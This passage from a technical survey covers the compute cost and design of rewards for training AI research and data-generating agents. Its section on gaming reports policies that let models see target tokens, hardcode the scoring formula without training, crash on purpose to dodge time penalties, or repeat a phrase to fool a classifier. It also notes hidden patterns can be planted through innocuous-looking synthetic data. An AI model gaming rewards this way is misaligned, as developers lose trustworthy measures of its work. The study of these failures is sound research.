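| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 after 40 batches | 0.246 after 68 batches |
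| Reward for the unchanged program | 0.480 | 0.307 |

Each pre-training run lasted 25 minutes, so one reward took 12,000 GPU-seconds, about 200 times as many as one SEAL test score took. If every idea had run to the end, the 68 batches would have taken about 29,000 GPU-hours.

The average reward rose in both tasks but stayed below what the unchanged program would have received, partly because failed ideas count as 0. Fewer failures could explain the entire improvement. If every pre-training idea that ran had scored the same as the unchanged program, increasing the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would have raised the average from 0.194 to 0.246.

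Si and colleagues found signs that the policy had learned to favor safe ideas in this way. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often, and the reasoning got much shorter during training. In the first pre-training batch, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, either replacing one standard normalization layer with another or averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. That number had risen to 119 by the last batch. The best reward in each batch fluctuated without improving.

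This happens because reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. Suppose one idea always earns 0.5, while a bolder one earns 0.7 a fifth of the time and otherwise crashes and earns nothing, for an average of 0.14. Training favors the safe idea, but a researcher who can test 256 ideas and needs only one good one would prefer the bold idea. SOAR partly avoids this problem because it rewards sets. Here each idea is rewarded separately, so the policy is not penalized for proposing the same one again.

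Si and colleagues tried showing the policy its earlier results, rewarding length, and penalizing similar ideas. None gave a clear early gain, so they stopped the runs. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies a similar collapse in research agents that write and run code. It points out that the usual explanation, that a model narrows as it trains on its own output, doesn't directly apply when the signal comes from running experiments.

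### Search with the same evaluator

Si and colleagues also used their system for evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model proposes a batch of ideas, and the system tests them. In later batches, the model combines ideas that beat the unchanged program and also proposes new ones unlike those already tried. The split between the two starts even, then shifts toward combinations.

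Within ten rounds, the search found a post-training method with 69.4% validation accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the unchanged program. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. In pre-training, the best idea cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

The search tested 500 post-training ideas per model, while reinforcement learning tested about 10,000. But the search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger than Qwen3-30B, so the difference isn't due only to the method. With 50 ideas and no feedback, Sonnet reached 60.4%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. The 69.4% is the highest of many validation scores, so it probably includes some luck.

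A fairer test compared the search with independent sampling, using GPT-5 for both. When each method generated up to 240 pre-training ideas, the search found better ones, which shows that the model used the results of earlier experiments. A single success can influence every later round of a search because the model sees it in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the many safe ideas in the same update can outweigh a rare success. But only Opus kept finding better ideas over the ten rounds of search, while Sonnet and GPT-5 leveled off early.

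### When fast programs dominate training

Si and colleagues gave every idea the same running time, but in most machine-learning work, programs can take anywhere from a second to hours. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that this variation can push a policy toward fast but mediocre solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle data-science contests. In each rollout, the policy wrote a program that trained a model and predicted the answers for a test set, and the contest score was the reward.

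Waiting for the slowest program would leave processors idle, so the trainer runs many programs at once and updates the policy as results arrive. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, a solution that the policy chooses with probability $\pi$ and that takes time $\Delta t$ returns about $\pi T/\Delta t$ results in a period $T$. Their remedy, the duration-aware gradient, multiplies each result's contribution by its running time, which cancels the $\Delta t$:

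$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\Delta t\;A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage. In practice, they divide $\Delta t$ by the batch average to keep updates from getting too large. The table works through an example in which the policy chooses two solutions equally often and both are better than its average.

| | Fast solution | Slow solution |
|---|---|---|
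| Running time | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Advantage | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Results in 1,000 seconds | 50 | 5 |
| Results × advantage | 5 | 2 |
| Results × advantage × running time | 50 | 200 |

Without the correction, the update favors the fast solution by 5 to 2, whereas the corrected update favors the slow one by 4 to 1, the ratio of their advantages.

The formula assumes that each solution gets a share of processor time equal to its probability. If each processor instead drew a new solution whenever it finished one, both solutions would return the same number of results in the long run, and the correction would favor slow solutions too much. Fast solutions would still have an advantage early on because their results arrive first, and slow ones may hit the time limit. The amount of correction a run needs therefore depends on how the trainer schedules its work.

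In one text-classification contest, the policy trained the ordinary way settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. With the duration-aware gradient, the policy found slower programs that scored higher, such as gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. Average running time still fell during training, so the correction only partly removed the drift toward faster programs.

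A small model's programs also crash often, and the contest score is the same whether a program nearly worked or failed immediately. Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. A failed program started at −10 and earned 0.1 for each milestone, such as loading the data or training a model. A frozen copy of Qwen added the lines of code that printed these milestones, because the policy could otherwise have learned to print them without doing the work.

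Each contest required training a separate policy for one to three days on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. These policies beat several larger models, all released in 2024, on 8 of 12 contests. Their scores were on average 22% better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used a search program but no further training. The same grader supplied the training rewards and the final scores, and each reported result is the best of 128 programs, so some of the lead may come from fitting that test set.

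### Time as a cost

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, started from a different goal. The duration-aware gradient tries to make running time irrelevant, while their method deliberately favors speed by charging for time:

$$\tilde r=r-\hat\rho\,\delta$$

Here $r$ is the score, $\delta$ is the running time and $\hat\rho$ is an estimate, based on the policy's past attempts, of how much reward its best choices earn per second. At a rate of 0.002 per second, a program that scores 0.80 in 100 seconds is worth 0.60, and one that scores 0.75 in 10 seconds is worth 0.73. As the policy improves, the rate rises and the penalty for slow programs grows.

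Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B on 22 MLE-bench contests and compared the average scores of its attempts within a fixed time budget. Penalizing time use raised these averages by a mean of 19.2%, excluding the contests with the largest and smallest differences. In an author-identification contest, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a program that ran in 13 seconds with an error of 0.727, while their method produced one that ran in 5 seconds with an error of 0.469. On a pre-training task like Si and colleagues', they report an 85.7% improvement in how far the loss fell below a target of 3.28, not in the loss itself.

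The tests had a fixed time budget, so they suited a method that penalizes time use. A developer who needs the best possible model and can wait for it would have less reason to use this reward.

### How policies game these rewards

In SOAR, the teacher writes only practice problems and has no access to the test, so it can raise its reward only by changing what the student learns. Policies that write programs or propose changes to them have more ways to cheat, because they also influence the code that produces the score.

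Several times during early development, ideas in Si and colleagues' pre-training task changed the model's attention so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and wrote a test procedure that reveals one token at a time. In the post-training task, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the system couldn't change.

Yang and colleagues describe a contest to find the phrase in a tweet that best expresses its sentiment. Answers are scored by how many words overlap with the correct phrase. Their policy learned to write the overlap formula into its program and search each test tweet for a good phrase, without training a model. They attribute this to the lack of feedback on intermediate steps, since the training data was hard to load correctly and the policy could earn some reward without doing so.

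Penalizing running time creates another loophole. A slow program with a modest score can end up below zero after the time penalty, while a program that crashes on its first line scores 0 and incurs almost no penalty. The policy could therefore earn a higher reward by failing immediately. Tian and Yang closed this loophole by giving every failed program a score of −10 and the time penalty for running to the full limit.

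### From small experiments to large ones

Researchers save compute in the inner loop by using small models, small datasets or short runs, but developers usually want methods that work at full size. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best ideas also help larger models or other datasets, and they warn that the gains may not carry over. If small experiments rank ideas in the wrong order, the policy learns to propose the wrong ones, and retesting the winners at full size won't recover the good ideas it stopped proposing.

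Earlier work is somewhat encouraging because it shows transfer between tasks. A network component that Zoph and Le found using word prediction also worked well for character prediction. Fan and colleagues trained a teacher on handwritten digits with a simple network, then used it to select training images from a harder dataset for a larger network, which needed only about half the usual data. SOAR's problems helped on OlympiadBench, which its teachers had never trained on. However, these results don't cover the jump from a 124-million-parameter model to a commercial one, and all of SOAR's experiments used the same 3-billion-parameter model.

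General skill at writing machine-learning programs may transfer more easily than a specific idea. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, using artificial contests with only 50 to 200 training examples each. Running a program on an ordinary contest took nearly 200 seconds on average. A policy may run many programs before it submits an answer, so 8 rollouts of 20 programs each would take almost nine hours of running time per contest at each training step. The small contests cut the average to under 15 seconds per program, which would reduce the total to about 40 minutes.

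Zhou and colleagues had language models take the structure of a real contest, move it to a new subject and write a program that generates data from a hidden rule with some noise. For example, a contest to classify animal photographs might become one about road damage, in which the share of edge pixels in an image determines how severe the damage is. Shrinking the real contests would have changed their test sets and made the published rankings useless for setting score thresholds. Simple solutions of increasing quality set the thresholds for partial credit instead.

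After GRPO on these small contests, three Qwen3 models won medals in real MLE-bench contests 20% to 67% more often, in relative terms, than versions trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The models had therefore learned something useful for full-size datasets without training on them. Their programs for a real contest still run on that contest's own data, so the run can reveal that an approach works only on 200 examples before anyone relies on it.

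## The cost of each reward in one worked training step

The runs described so far used different models, batch sizes and hardware, so this section compares the compute each type of reward needs in one example training step. The policy has 7 billion parameters. The step samples 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, so it needs 1,024 rewards. Each prompt has 200 tokens and each rollout has 1,000. As in earlier sections, a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second when it reads text or trains.

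### Generating the rollouts and updating the policy

Generation runs far below that rate, so a measured speed gives a better estimate than an operation count. *SPEC-RL* (2025) presents a method that speeds up training by reusing parts of old rollouts, and it also reports timings for ordinary GRPO. With ordinary GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight H100 GPUs generated 1,033 million tokens over 90 steps. Generation took 768 seconds per step, which works out to about 1,870 tokens per GPU-second. At 2,000 tokens per GPU-second for the slightly smaller policy here, the 1,024 responses take 512 GPU-seconds, or 0.5 each, compared with 36 GPU-seconds in total at the full rate.

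For the update, the $6N$ rule gives $6\times7\times10^9\times1{,}200\approx5.0\times10^{13}$ operations per rollout, which take 0.126 GPU-seconds. The whole update takes 129 GPU-seconds. Excluding the reward, each rollout therefore takes about 0.63 GPU-seconds in total, and the step takes 641 GPU-seconds, or 80 seconds on eight GPUs.

### Adding the reward

A reward model with 7 billion parameters processes the 1,200 tokens of prompt and response once. That takes $2\times7\times10^9\times1{,}200\approx1.7\times10^{13}$ operations, or 0.042 GPU-seconds. The judge in this example is the same size and processes the same text, but then generates 1,000 tokens at the policy's speed, for a total of 0.54 GPU-seconds.

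Two of the signals run on ordinary processors. An answer match takes 10 milliseconds on one core, and a suite of ten short tests takes one second. The table prices an hour on one core at an assumed fiftieth of the price of an hour on a GPU. The last two rows use the measured costs of one SEAL training run and one pre-training experiment by Si and colleagues.

| Reward | GPU-seconds each | GPU time for 1,024 | Cost relative to reward model | Cost relative to generation and update |
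|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 0.0002 | 0.2 seconds | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Ten short tests | 0.02 | 20 seconds | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 7B reward model | 0.042 | 43 seconds | 1 | 0.07 |
| 7B judge writing 1,000 tokens | 0.54 | 9 minutes | 13 | 0.9 |
| SEAL training run | 58 | 16 hours | 1,400 | 92 |
| 25-minute run on eight GPUs | 12,000 | 3,400 hours | 290,000 | 19,000 |

The first three signals add at most 7% to the step's GPU time, and the judge nearly doubles it. With either kind of training run, generation and the update become a negligible part of the total. A policy that proposes research ideas could write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before each one, which at this speed would take 50 GPU-seconds, or 0.4% of the GPU time used for the reward.

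Other versions of these signals would take more compute. A 32-billion-parameter judge writing 1,000 tokens would take roughly 2.5 GPU-seconds per reward. SEAL's GPU time triples to 49 GPU-hours if the trainer averages three runs per self-edit, as Zweiger and colleagues did. The last row is for training a 124-million-parameter model, so it greatly understates the compute needed to test the same ideas on a model as large as the policy.

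### Measured step times

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO steps that also had 1,024 rollouts, training a 14-billion-parameter policy on 32 GPUs. The table compares the worked step with their measurements and those from *SPEC-RL*. The *SPEC-RL* rows don't add up to 100% because those runs also spent time on extra forward passes and other overhead.

| Step | Generation | Reward | Update |
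|---|---|---|---|
| Worked step, answer match | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Worked step, reward model | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| Worked step, judge | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| *RollPacker*, mathematics rules | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| *RollPacker*, code tests | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| *RollPacker*, 7B judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| *SPEC-RL*, Qwen3 8B, answer match | 61% | 6% | 21% |
| *SPEC-RL*, Qwen3 1.7B, answer match | 61% | 18% | 11% |
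| *SPEC-RL*, Llama 1B, answer match | 56% | 26% | 9% |

The worked step has about the right balance between generation and updating. Its judge takes a much larger share of the step than the measured judge, which was half the size of its policy and probably wrote short verdicts. At the example's speeds, a 7-billion-parameter judge that only read the text would take about 3% of the step for a 14-billion-parameter policy.

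The discrepancy is larger for answer matching, which should take almost no time but took between 5% and 26% of the measured steps. In the 8-billion-parameter run, Math-Verify took 73 seconds to check 8,192 answers while the eight GPUs waited, or 0.07 GPU-seconds per reward. In the same run, one forward pass by an 8-billion-parameter model over all the rollouts took 67 seconds, or 0.065 GPU-seconds each. Math-Verify used no GPU, yet it held up training slightly longer than a reward model of that size would have. Matching took 73 to 106 seconds in all three runs, so its share was largest for the smallest policy, whose other stages were fastest.

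The forward pass also provides a check on the reward model's estimated GPU time. Scaled down to 7 billion parameters and 1,200 tokens, it would take a little under 0.05 GPU-seconds, compared with 0.042 from the operation count.

When responses are longer, a reward whose computing time doesn't grow with length takes a smaller share of the step. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model when responses could reach 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 or more. The shares can also change within a run. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that a few unusually long samples made generation time jump at one step.

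Software repair adds the time needed to start a sandbox for every rollout. In *RollArt* (2025), Gao, Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 366 seconds per step, of which generation took 54%, training 23% and starting the sandboxes 15%. When sandboxes timed out, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting them took 78% of the rollout time. Such failures affected about one in ten steps in the team's production runs.

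### Waiting for slow tests and idle judges

Developers pay for processors that are waiting as well as those that are working, and a few slow rewards can cause much more waiting than their share of the work would suggest. The code runs in *RollPacker* limited each test to 30 seconds, and about 5% of cases reached that limit. If 5% of the programs in the worked step did the same, those 51 programs would use about 1,500 core-seconds, more than the other 973 combined. If the eight GPUs also had to wait 30 seconds for the last test, they would lose 240 GPU-seconds, twelve times the estimated cost of the tests.

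After the team had shortened generation by other means, rewards took nearly 22% of the total time. The team's remedy was to set the time limit $T$ from the longest run of any correct program so far, $T_{\text{anchor}}$:

$$T=\min\big(\max(2,\;1.5\,T_{\text{anchor}}),\;30\big)\text{ seconds}$$

If the slowest correct program took 4 seconds, the verifier stops later programs after 6 seconds. This limit made generation and testing together 1.6 times as fast on average. As with proof checking, a shorter limit can reject correct but slow programs.

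Judges cause a different kind of waste, because the GPUs reserved for them have little to do until rollouts finish. Developers often reserve these GPUs so that the judge doesn't compete with the policy for memory. The reserved GPU ran at about 22.6% utilization in *RollPacker* and 7.4% in *RollArt*. At those rates, a developer pays for roughly 4 to 14 times as much hardware as the judging uses, so the judge in the worked step could take up between 2 and 7 GPU-seconds per reward instead of 0.54.

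Sharing hardware can recover much of this. RollPacker runs the judge and the policy on the same GPUs and keeps part of the judge's weights in ordinary memory. RollArt sends responses to a pool of GPUs that other jobs also use. In a test with 16 GPUs, this raised the utilization of the judge's hardware from 6% to 88% and cut rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds. Rollouts were faster largely because the policy gained the four GPUs that the judge had occupied. The judging still used GPUs elsewhere, which also cost money.

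### Computing rewards while other rollouts continue

A trainer can start computing each reward as soon as its rollout finishes, without waiting for the rest of the batch. *MiMo* (2025) does this because judging code left GPUs idle, though mathematics rewards were quick to compute. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), the sandbox returns the score at the end of its last interaction with the policy. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) moves code execution to separate machines, which return results in 0.3 seconds on average, including scheduling time.

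This works well because most rollouts finish long before the last one, so only the last few rewards have to be computed after generation ends. In *RollPacker*'s runs, three-quarters of responses had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had 16,000. *History Rhymes* reports a step in which the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation time.

If generation takes time $a$ and the rewards take time $b$ on separate hardware, overlapping them reduces the total from $a+b$ to $\max(a,b)$ at best. The speedup is therefore at most 2, which requires $a=b$. Gao and colleagues measured speedups of 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies also wrote longer responses, so rewards took a smaller share of the time and overlapping could save less. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports a speedup of 1.17 on 256 GPUs.

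Overlapping generation with evaluation saves very little time for full-evaluation rewards. If a policy takes one minute to write its ideas and each experiment takes 25 minutes, running the two at the same time saves less than 4%.

Running the experiments in parallel shortens the wait much more, up to a limit. On the 1,024 GPUs that Si and colleagues used for each batch of 128 ideas, the 1,024 rewards would take eight batches, or 200 minutes. With 8,192 GPUs they would take 25 minutes, and adding more GPUs could not shorten that without changing the experiment. At that rate, a thousand steps would still take over 17 days. Each step uses 3,400 GPU-hours either way, and more if the extra GPUs sit idle while the policy generates its next ideas.

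### Updating the policy before every reward arrives

Fully asynchronous training removes the wait at the end of each step. The policy keeps generating rollouts while the trainer updates it with those that already have rewards. Generation and training need GPUs at the same time, so *Miles v0.1* (2026) requires a separate group of GPUs for each.

When rewards are slow to compute, training without waiting for all of them can save a lot of time. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a policy to write machine-learning programs and runs those programs to score them. Its average step took 97.0 minutes when the trainer waited for every program and 50.8 when it didn't. In two runs, every task's count was within two steps of the median, which rules out a bias toward fast tasks but not the bias toward fast solutions within a task that Yang and colleagues found. For coding agents, *LEGO-RL* (2026) estimates 1.9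 hours per step with waiting and 1.0 without, after correcting for a difference in computing speed.

Asynchrony can't make rollouts or rewards arrive faster than the hardware produces them. In the *LEGO-RL* runs, the trainer still spent 41% of its time waiting for rollouts with one agent program and 66% with another. *PEARL* (2026) reports that generation and its sandboxes took 81.8% of the time on software tasks, even when generation had four times as many GPUs as training. *Sandman* (2026) points out that a waiting rollout also occupies one of a limited number of slots. If a system has 128 slots and each rollout takes a minute to write, it finishes 128 rollouts a minute, but only 64 if each must also wait a minute for a sandbox.

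The drawback of asynchrony is that the policy learns from older rollouts. RollArt limits a rollout's age, counted in updates. Raising the limit above one made steps at most 1.22 times as fast, and a limit of two slightly slowed the policy's later progress toward a target score. With SEAL, the rewards may also be out of date.

### Few rewards or many

The table of GPU-seconds leaves out whatever a developer must buy before training starts. Suppose a reward model needs 10,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each, the price in Banerjee and colleagues' study. The labels cost $13,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, training the reward model on them costs less than $2 more, and each score costs about $0.00002. The alternative is to pay GPT-4o about $0.0033 per verdict, its price with reasoning in the xVerify tests. The two cost the same after $n$ rewards, where

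$$n=\frac{13{,}000}{0.00330-0.00002}\approx4.0\text{ million}$$

That is about 3,900 steps. The next table spreads the cost of the labels over runs of different lengths, assuming the tests for the last two rows already exist.

| Reward | Cost each over 10 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model with new labels | $1.27 | $0.013 | $0.0013 |
| GPT-4o as judge | $0.0033 | $0.0033 | $0.0033 |
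| SEAL training run | $0.032 | $0.032 | $0.032 |
| 25-minute run on eight GPUs | $6.67 | $6.67 | $6.67 |

Over a 10-step run, SEAL rewards cost a fortieth as much as rewards from a newly trained reward model, and they remain cheaper for about 400 steps. Zweiger and colleagues' two rounds on SQuAD took 24 GPU-hours, or $48 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus the fees for grading with GPT-4.1. A reward with a very high marginal cost can therefore be affordable for a short run, provided that the test questions are free.

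The break-even point between labels and a judge depends heavily on the judge's price. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 13 cents per response in the cheap-verifier study, and at that price the labels pay for themselves after about 98,000 rewards, or 95 steps. At Gemma 4 26B's price of $0.00045 per response, the break-even point is 30 million rewards.

Labels also have to stay useful until that point. If the policy changes so much that the developer must buy a new set every 1,000 steps, each reward costs about four times as much as GPT-4o's verdict, and the reward model never becomes the cheaper option. A suitable downloaded reward model is cheaper than any of these judges from the first reward.

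## Cheaper substitutes for a full training run

Testing a model after training it on a thousand texts gives a single score, which doesn't show which texts helped and which did harm. If every text received the same reward, a useful text would get no more credit than a useless one in the same batch, and the difference would emerge only over many runs. SEAL avoids this problem by training a separate copy of the model on each text, which takes about 58 GPU-seconds per text.

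Researchers can reduce the cost by extracting a separate reward for every text from a single training run, replacing the run with a quicker measurement, predicting its result, or doing the run for only some of the rollouts.

### A reward for each example from one run

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, introduce the Dataset Policy Gradient, developed at Stanford. The policy is a generator that writes a dataset $D$. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ trains a second model, the target model, on $D$, and $\Phi$ is the trained model's score. The aim is to find the generator weights $\theta$ that give

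$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\Phi(\mathcal{A}(D))\big]$$

To divide the credit, the method multiplies the training loss of each example $i$ by a weight $w_i$. Every weight equals 1, so training goes exactly as it normally would. But it is now possible to calculate how the final score would change if one weight were slightly higher, and that derivative becomes the example's reward:

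$$r_i=\frac{\partial\,\Phi(\mathcal{A}(w,D))}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}$$

A positive reward means that more emphasis on the example would have improved the score. This reward is a metagradient, a derivative of the result of training with respect to one of the training settings.

One update of the generator takes five steps:

1. Sample several outputs from the generator for each prompt in a batch.
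2. Combine the outputs into a dataset and train a fresh copy of the target model on it.
3. Compute the trained model's score.
4. Work backward through the whole training run to get the derivative of the score with respect to every example's weight.
5. Use these derivatives as rewards in GRPO, update the generator and discard the trained copy.

Suppose a target model has a single parameter $\varphi$, which starts at 0 and should be 2, and its score is $\Phi=-\tfrac12(\varphi-2)^2$. Example A has weight $w_A$ and loss $\tfrac12(\varphi-3)^2$, which pulls $\varphi$ toward 3. Example B has weight $w_B$ and loss $\tfrac12(\varphi+1)^2$, which pulls it toward −1. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives $\varphi=0.1(3w_A-w_B)$. When both weights are 1, $\varphi$ is 0.2, the score is −1.62, and the slope of the score with respect to $\varphi$ is 1.8.

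| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $\varphi$ per unit of weight | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Reward (the change times 1.8) | +0.54 | −0.18 |
| Advantage, if both came from the same prompt | +1 | −1 |
| Reward if both simply received the run's score | −1.62 | −1.62 |

The derivatives correctly favor A, while the shared score can't separate the two.

The backward calculation needs the target model's state at every training step, and storing all those states would take too much memory. *GUILD* (2026), which uses metagradients to value demonstrations for imitation learning, describes a remedy called REPLAY. It saves a few checkpoints and re-runs the steps between them to recover the other states as needed, which takes less memory but more compute.

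This can greatly reduce the compute needed per reward. In Thrush and colleagues' biggest experiment, the target model trained on 98,304 short texts for each update of the generator, so one run and its backward calculation produced 98,304 rewards instead of one.

### How close the derivatives come to the true gradient

A change in the generator makes some texts more common and others rarer. The ideal policy gradient would account for this by sampling new datasets and training on them. The Dataset Policy Gradient keeps the old dataset and changes its weights instead, so a text that has become twice as likely counts twice. In symbols, $w_i=\pi_\theta(x_i)/\pi_{\theta_0}(x_i)$, where $\theta_0$ stands for the generator's current weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the reweighted objective at $\theta_0$ is

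$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a separate reward for each example. The only error comes from treating a reweighted dataset as a new one. Counting one text twice moves the target model in the same average direction as sampling two texts, but with more noise.

Thrush and colleagues prove that the gap between the two gradients is at most of order

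$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T}$$

where $\eta$ is the target model's learning rate, $B$ its batch size and $T$ the number of training steps. The approximation is therefore best with large batches, small learning rates and short runs. The proof assumes that the target model trains by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a smooth, convex loss, and that the generator uses the plain policy gradient. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the successful experiments used GRPO and a different optimizer. The theorem explains why the method is reasonable but doesn't guarantee its accuracy in those experiments.

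### Hidden pictures and foreign languages

The experiments used strange targets, which made success easy to recognize. In every experiment, the generator, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, paraphrased English Wikipedia articles, and its prompt never mentioned the target. In one experiment, the score measured whether a 21-by-21 patch of weights in GPT-2, a small language model, rose and fell in the pattern of a QR code. After 200 updates of the generator, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases produced a code that a phone could scan. The team ran this experiment only once.

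Thrush and colleagues compared their method with a baseline on a smaller picture, the number 67 in 6 by 7 pixels. The baseline gave every text in a dataset the score of the whole run. Only their method produced a perfect picture, on a second attempt with different articles, even though they had tuned the learning rate only for the baseline. The paraphrases still looked like ordinary paraphrases, so someone who read the data would not have found the pattern. The researchers warn that an attacker could use the same technique to plant a bias or behavior in a model.

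They also tried a more practical objective, the target model's loss on story passages in another language. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on unseen passages, before and after training on text from different sources. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Each run on generated text used 10 million tokens. The last row comes from ordinary fine-tuning on about 2,300 real passages.

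| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| One reward per run | 132.0 | 228.6 | 96.7 | 138.4 |
| Reward from a language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| Dataset Policy Gradient, SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Dataset Policy Gradient, Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
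| Real passages of the same kind | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

With the Adam optimizer in the inner loop, the generator switched to the right language even though its instructions and source articles were in English. Using the language classifier as the reward took much less compute, but the generator learned to exploit it. In the Spanish run, the generator ended up repeating the words for "in the year", which the classifier classified as Spanish.

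### Why the optimizer matters

For a single SGD step, the reward reduces to the product of two gradients, which measures how far the example pushes the target model in a helpful direction. Adam also divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so an example affects the size of the steps as well as their direction. The derivative has to include both effects.

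The difference between Adam and SGD was large. Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD, but the resulting generators neither drew the picture accurately nor reliably wrote in the right language. In another test, the target was a random 32-character string that appeared nowhere in the prompts. The Adam version learned to write it, while the SGD version and the one-reward baseline made no progress. Older methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data usually ignore the optimizer, and these results suggest they lose useful information by doing so.

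The method's main restriction is that the score must be differentiable. The probability of a reference answer is differentiable, but the number of correct answers and a verdict from GPT-4.1 are not. A developer could adapt SEAL's task by replacing the test score with the probability of the reference answers, though this would reward a copy for predicting their exact wording rather than for answering correctly.

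The evidence also comes from small models and short runs. The experiments with up to 96 inner steps used GPT-2, and limited compute restricted those with a 1-billion-parameter target model to one step. More steps can matter, because when the goal was to shrink GPT-2's weights, a generator trained with one inner step stopped improving early. A derivative describes only a small change in emphasis, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of adding or removing a large amount of similar text.

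### Reading an explanation instead of training on it

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, compute the reward without an inner training run. Their policy is a teacher model that is given a problem and its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A frozen student model is then given the problem, the explanation and the solution, and the reward depends on the probability the student assigns to the solution.

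For a question $q$, explanation $t$ and solution $s$, the first part of the reward is

$$r^{\text{SS}}=\text{avg}\,\{\log\pi_s(s\mid t,q)\}+\alpha\,\min\,\{\log\pi_s(s\mid t,q)\}$$

The average and minimum are taken over the solution's tokens. Including the minimum means that a single token to which the student assigns very low probability still lowers the reward substantially, even in a long solution that is otherwise easy to predict. If this were the only reward, a teacher would score highest by copying the solution into its explanation.

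The second part, $r^{\text{KL}}$, penalizes such shortcuts. At each token of the explanation, it measures the KL divergence between the predictions of the teacher, which sees the solution, and those of the student, which sees only the question and the explanation so far. If the teacher suddenly states the answer, the student assigns those tokens low probability and the penalty is large. The full reward, $r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda r^{\text{KL}}$, therefore favors explanations whose steps the student could follow.

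Both parts need only one forward pass by the student and one by the teacher. If the text has 4,000 tokens and both models have 7 billion parameters, the two passes take about 0.3 GPU-seconds at the speed assumed in the previous section. Cetin and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter teacher for 125 steps with 1,024 explanations per step. On these assumptions, all 128,000 rewards would take about 10 GPU-hours, compared with more than 2,000 if each reward took as much GPU time as a SEAL training run.

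They then fine-tuned new students on the teacher's explanations. For comparison, other students trained on reasoning that much larger models had written and earlier projects had filtered and edited. The table gives average scores on two mathematics benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark.

| Student | Training examples | Larger models' reasoning | The teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
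| 7 billion parameters | 1,000 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 17,000 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion parameters | 17,000 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

One benchmark, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by 1.1 points. The gaps with 17,000 examples are therefore modest. Still, the students actually trained on this text, so the result is good evidence that the substitute reward selects useful training data.

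The reward doesn't directly measure what a student retains. It measures whether an explanation makes one known solution more probable while the explanation is still in context, so it is no higher for a method that would also work on other problems. It also requires a solution to every training problem. Learnability, the reward that took less compute in the SOAR study, didn't require solutions, but it measured only how hard a problem was for the student.

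### Measuring what a student learns in conversation

Two tutoring systems from 2026 also keep the student's weights fixed, but they test what it can do after a conversation. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, train a tutor called Eduardo to help a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model with mathematics problems. Before training, the student attempts a variant of each problem 16 times without help. After the tutoring conversation, it attempts the variant another 16 times. If the success rates are $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$, a positive gain is

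$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}$$

A student that improves from 4 correct answers out of 16 to 10 has achieved half of the possible improvement, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. The reward is also lower when the tutor is long-winded.

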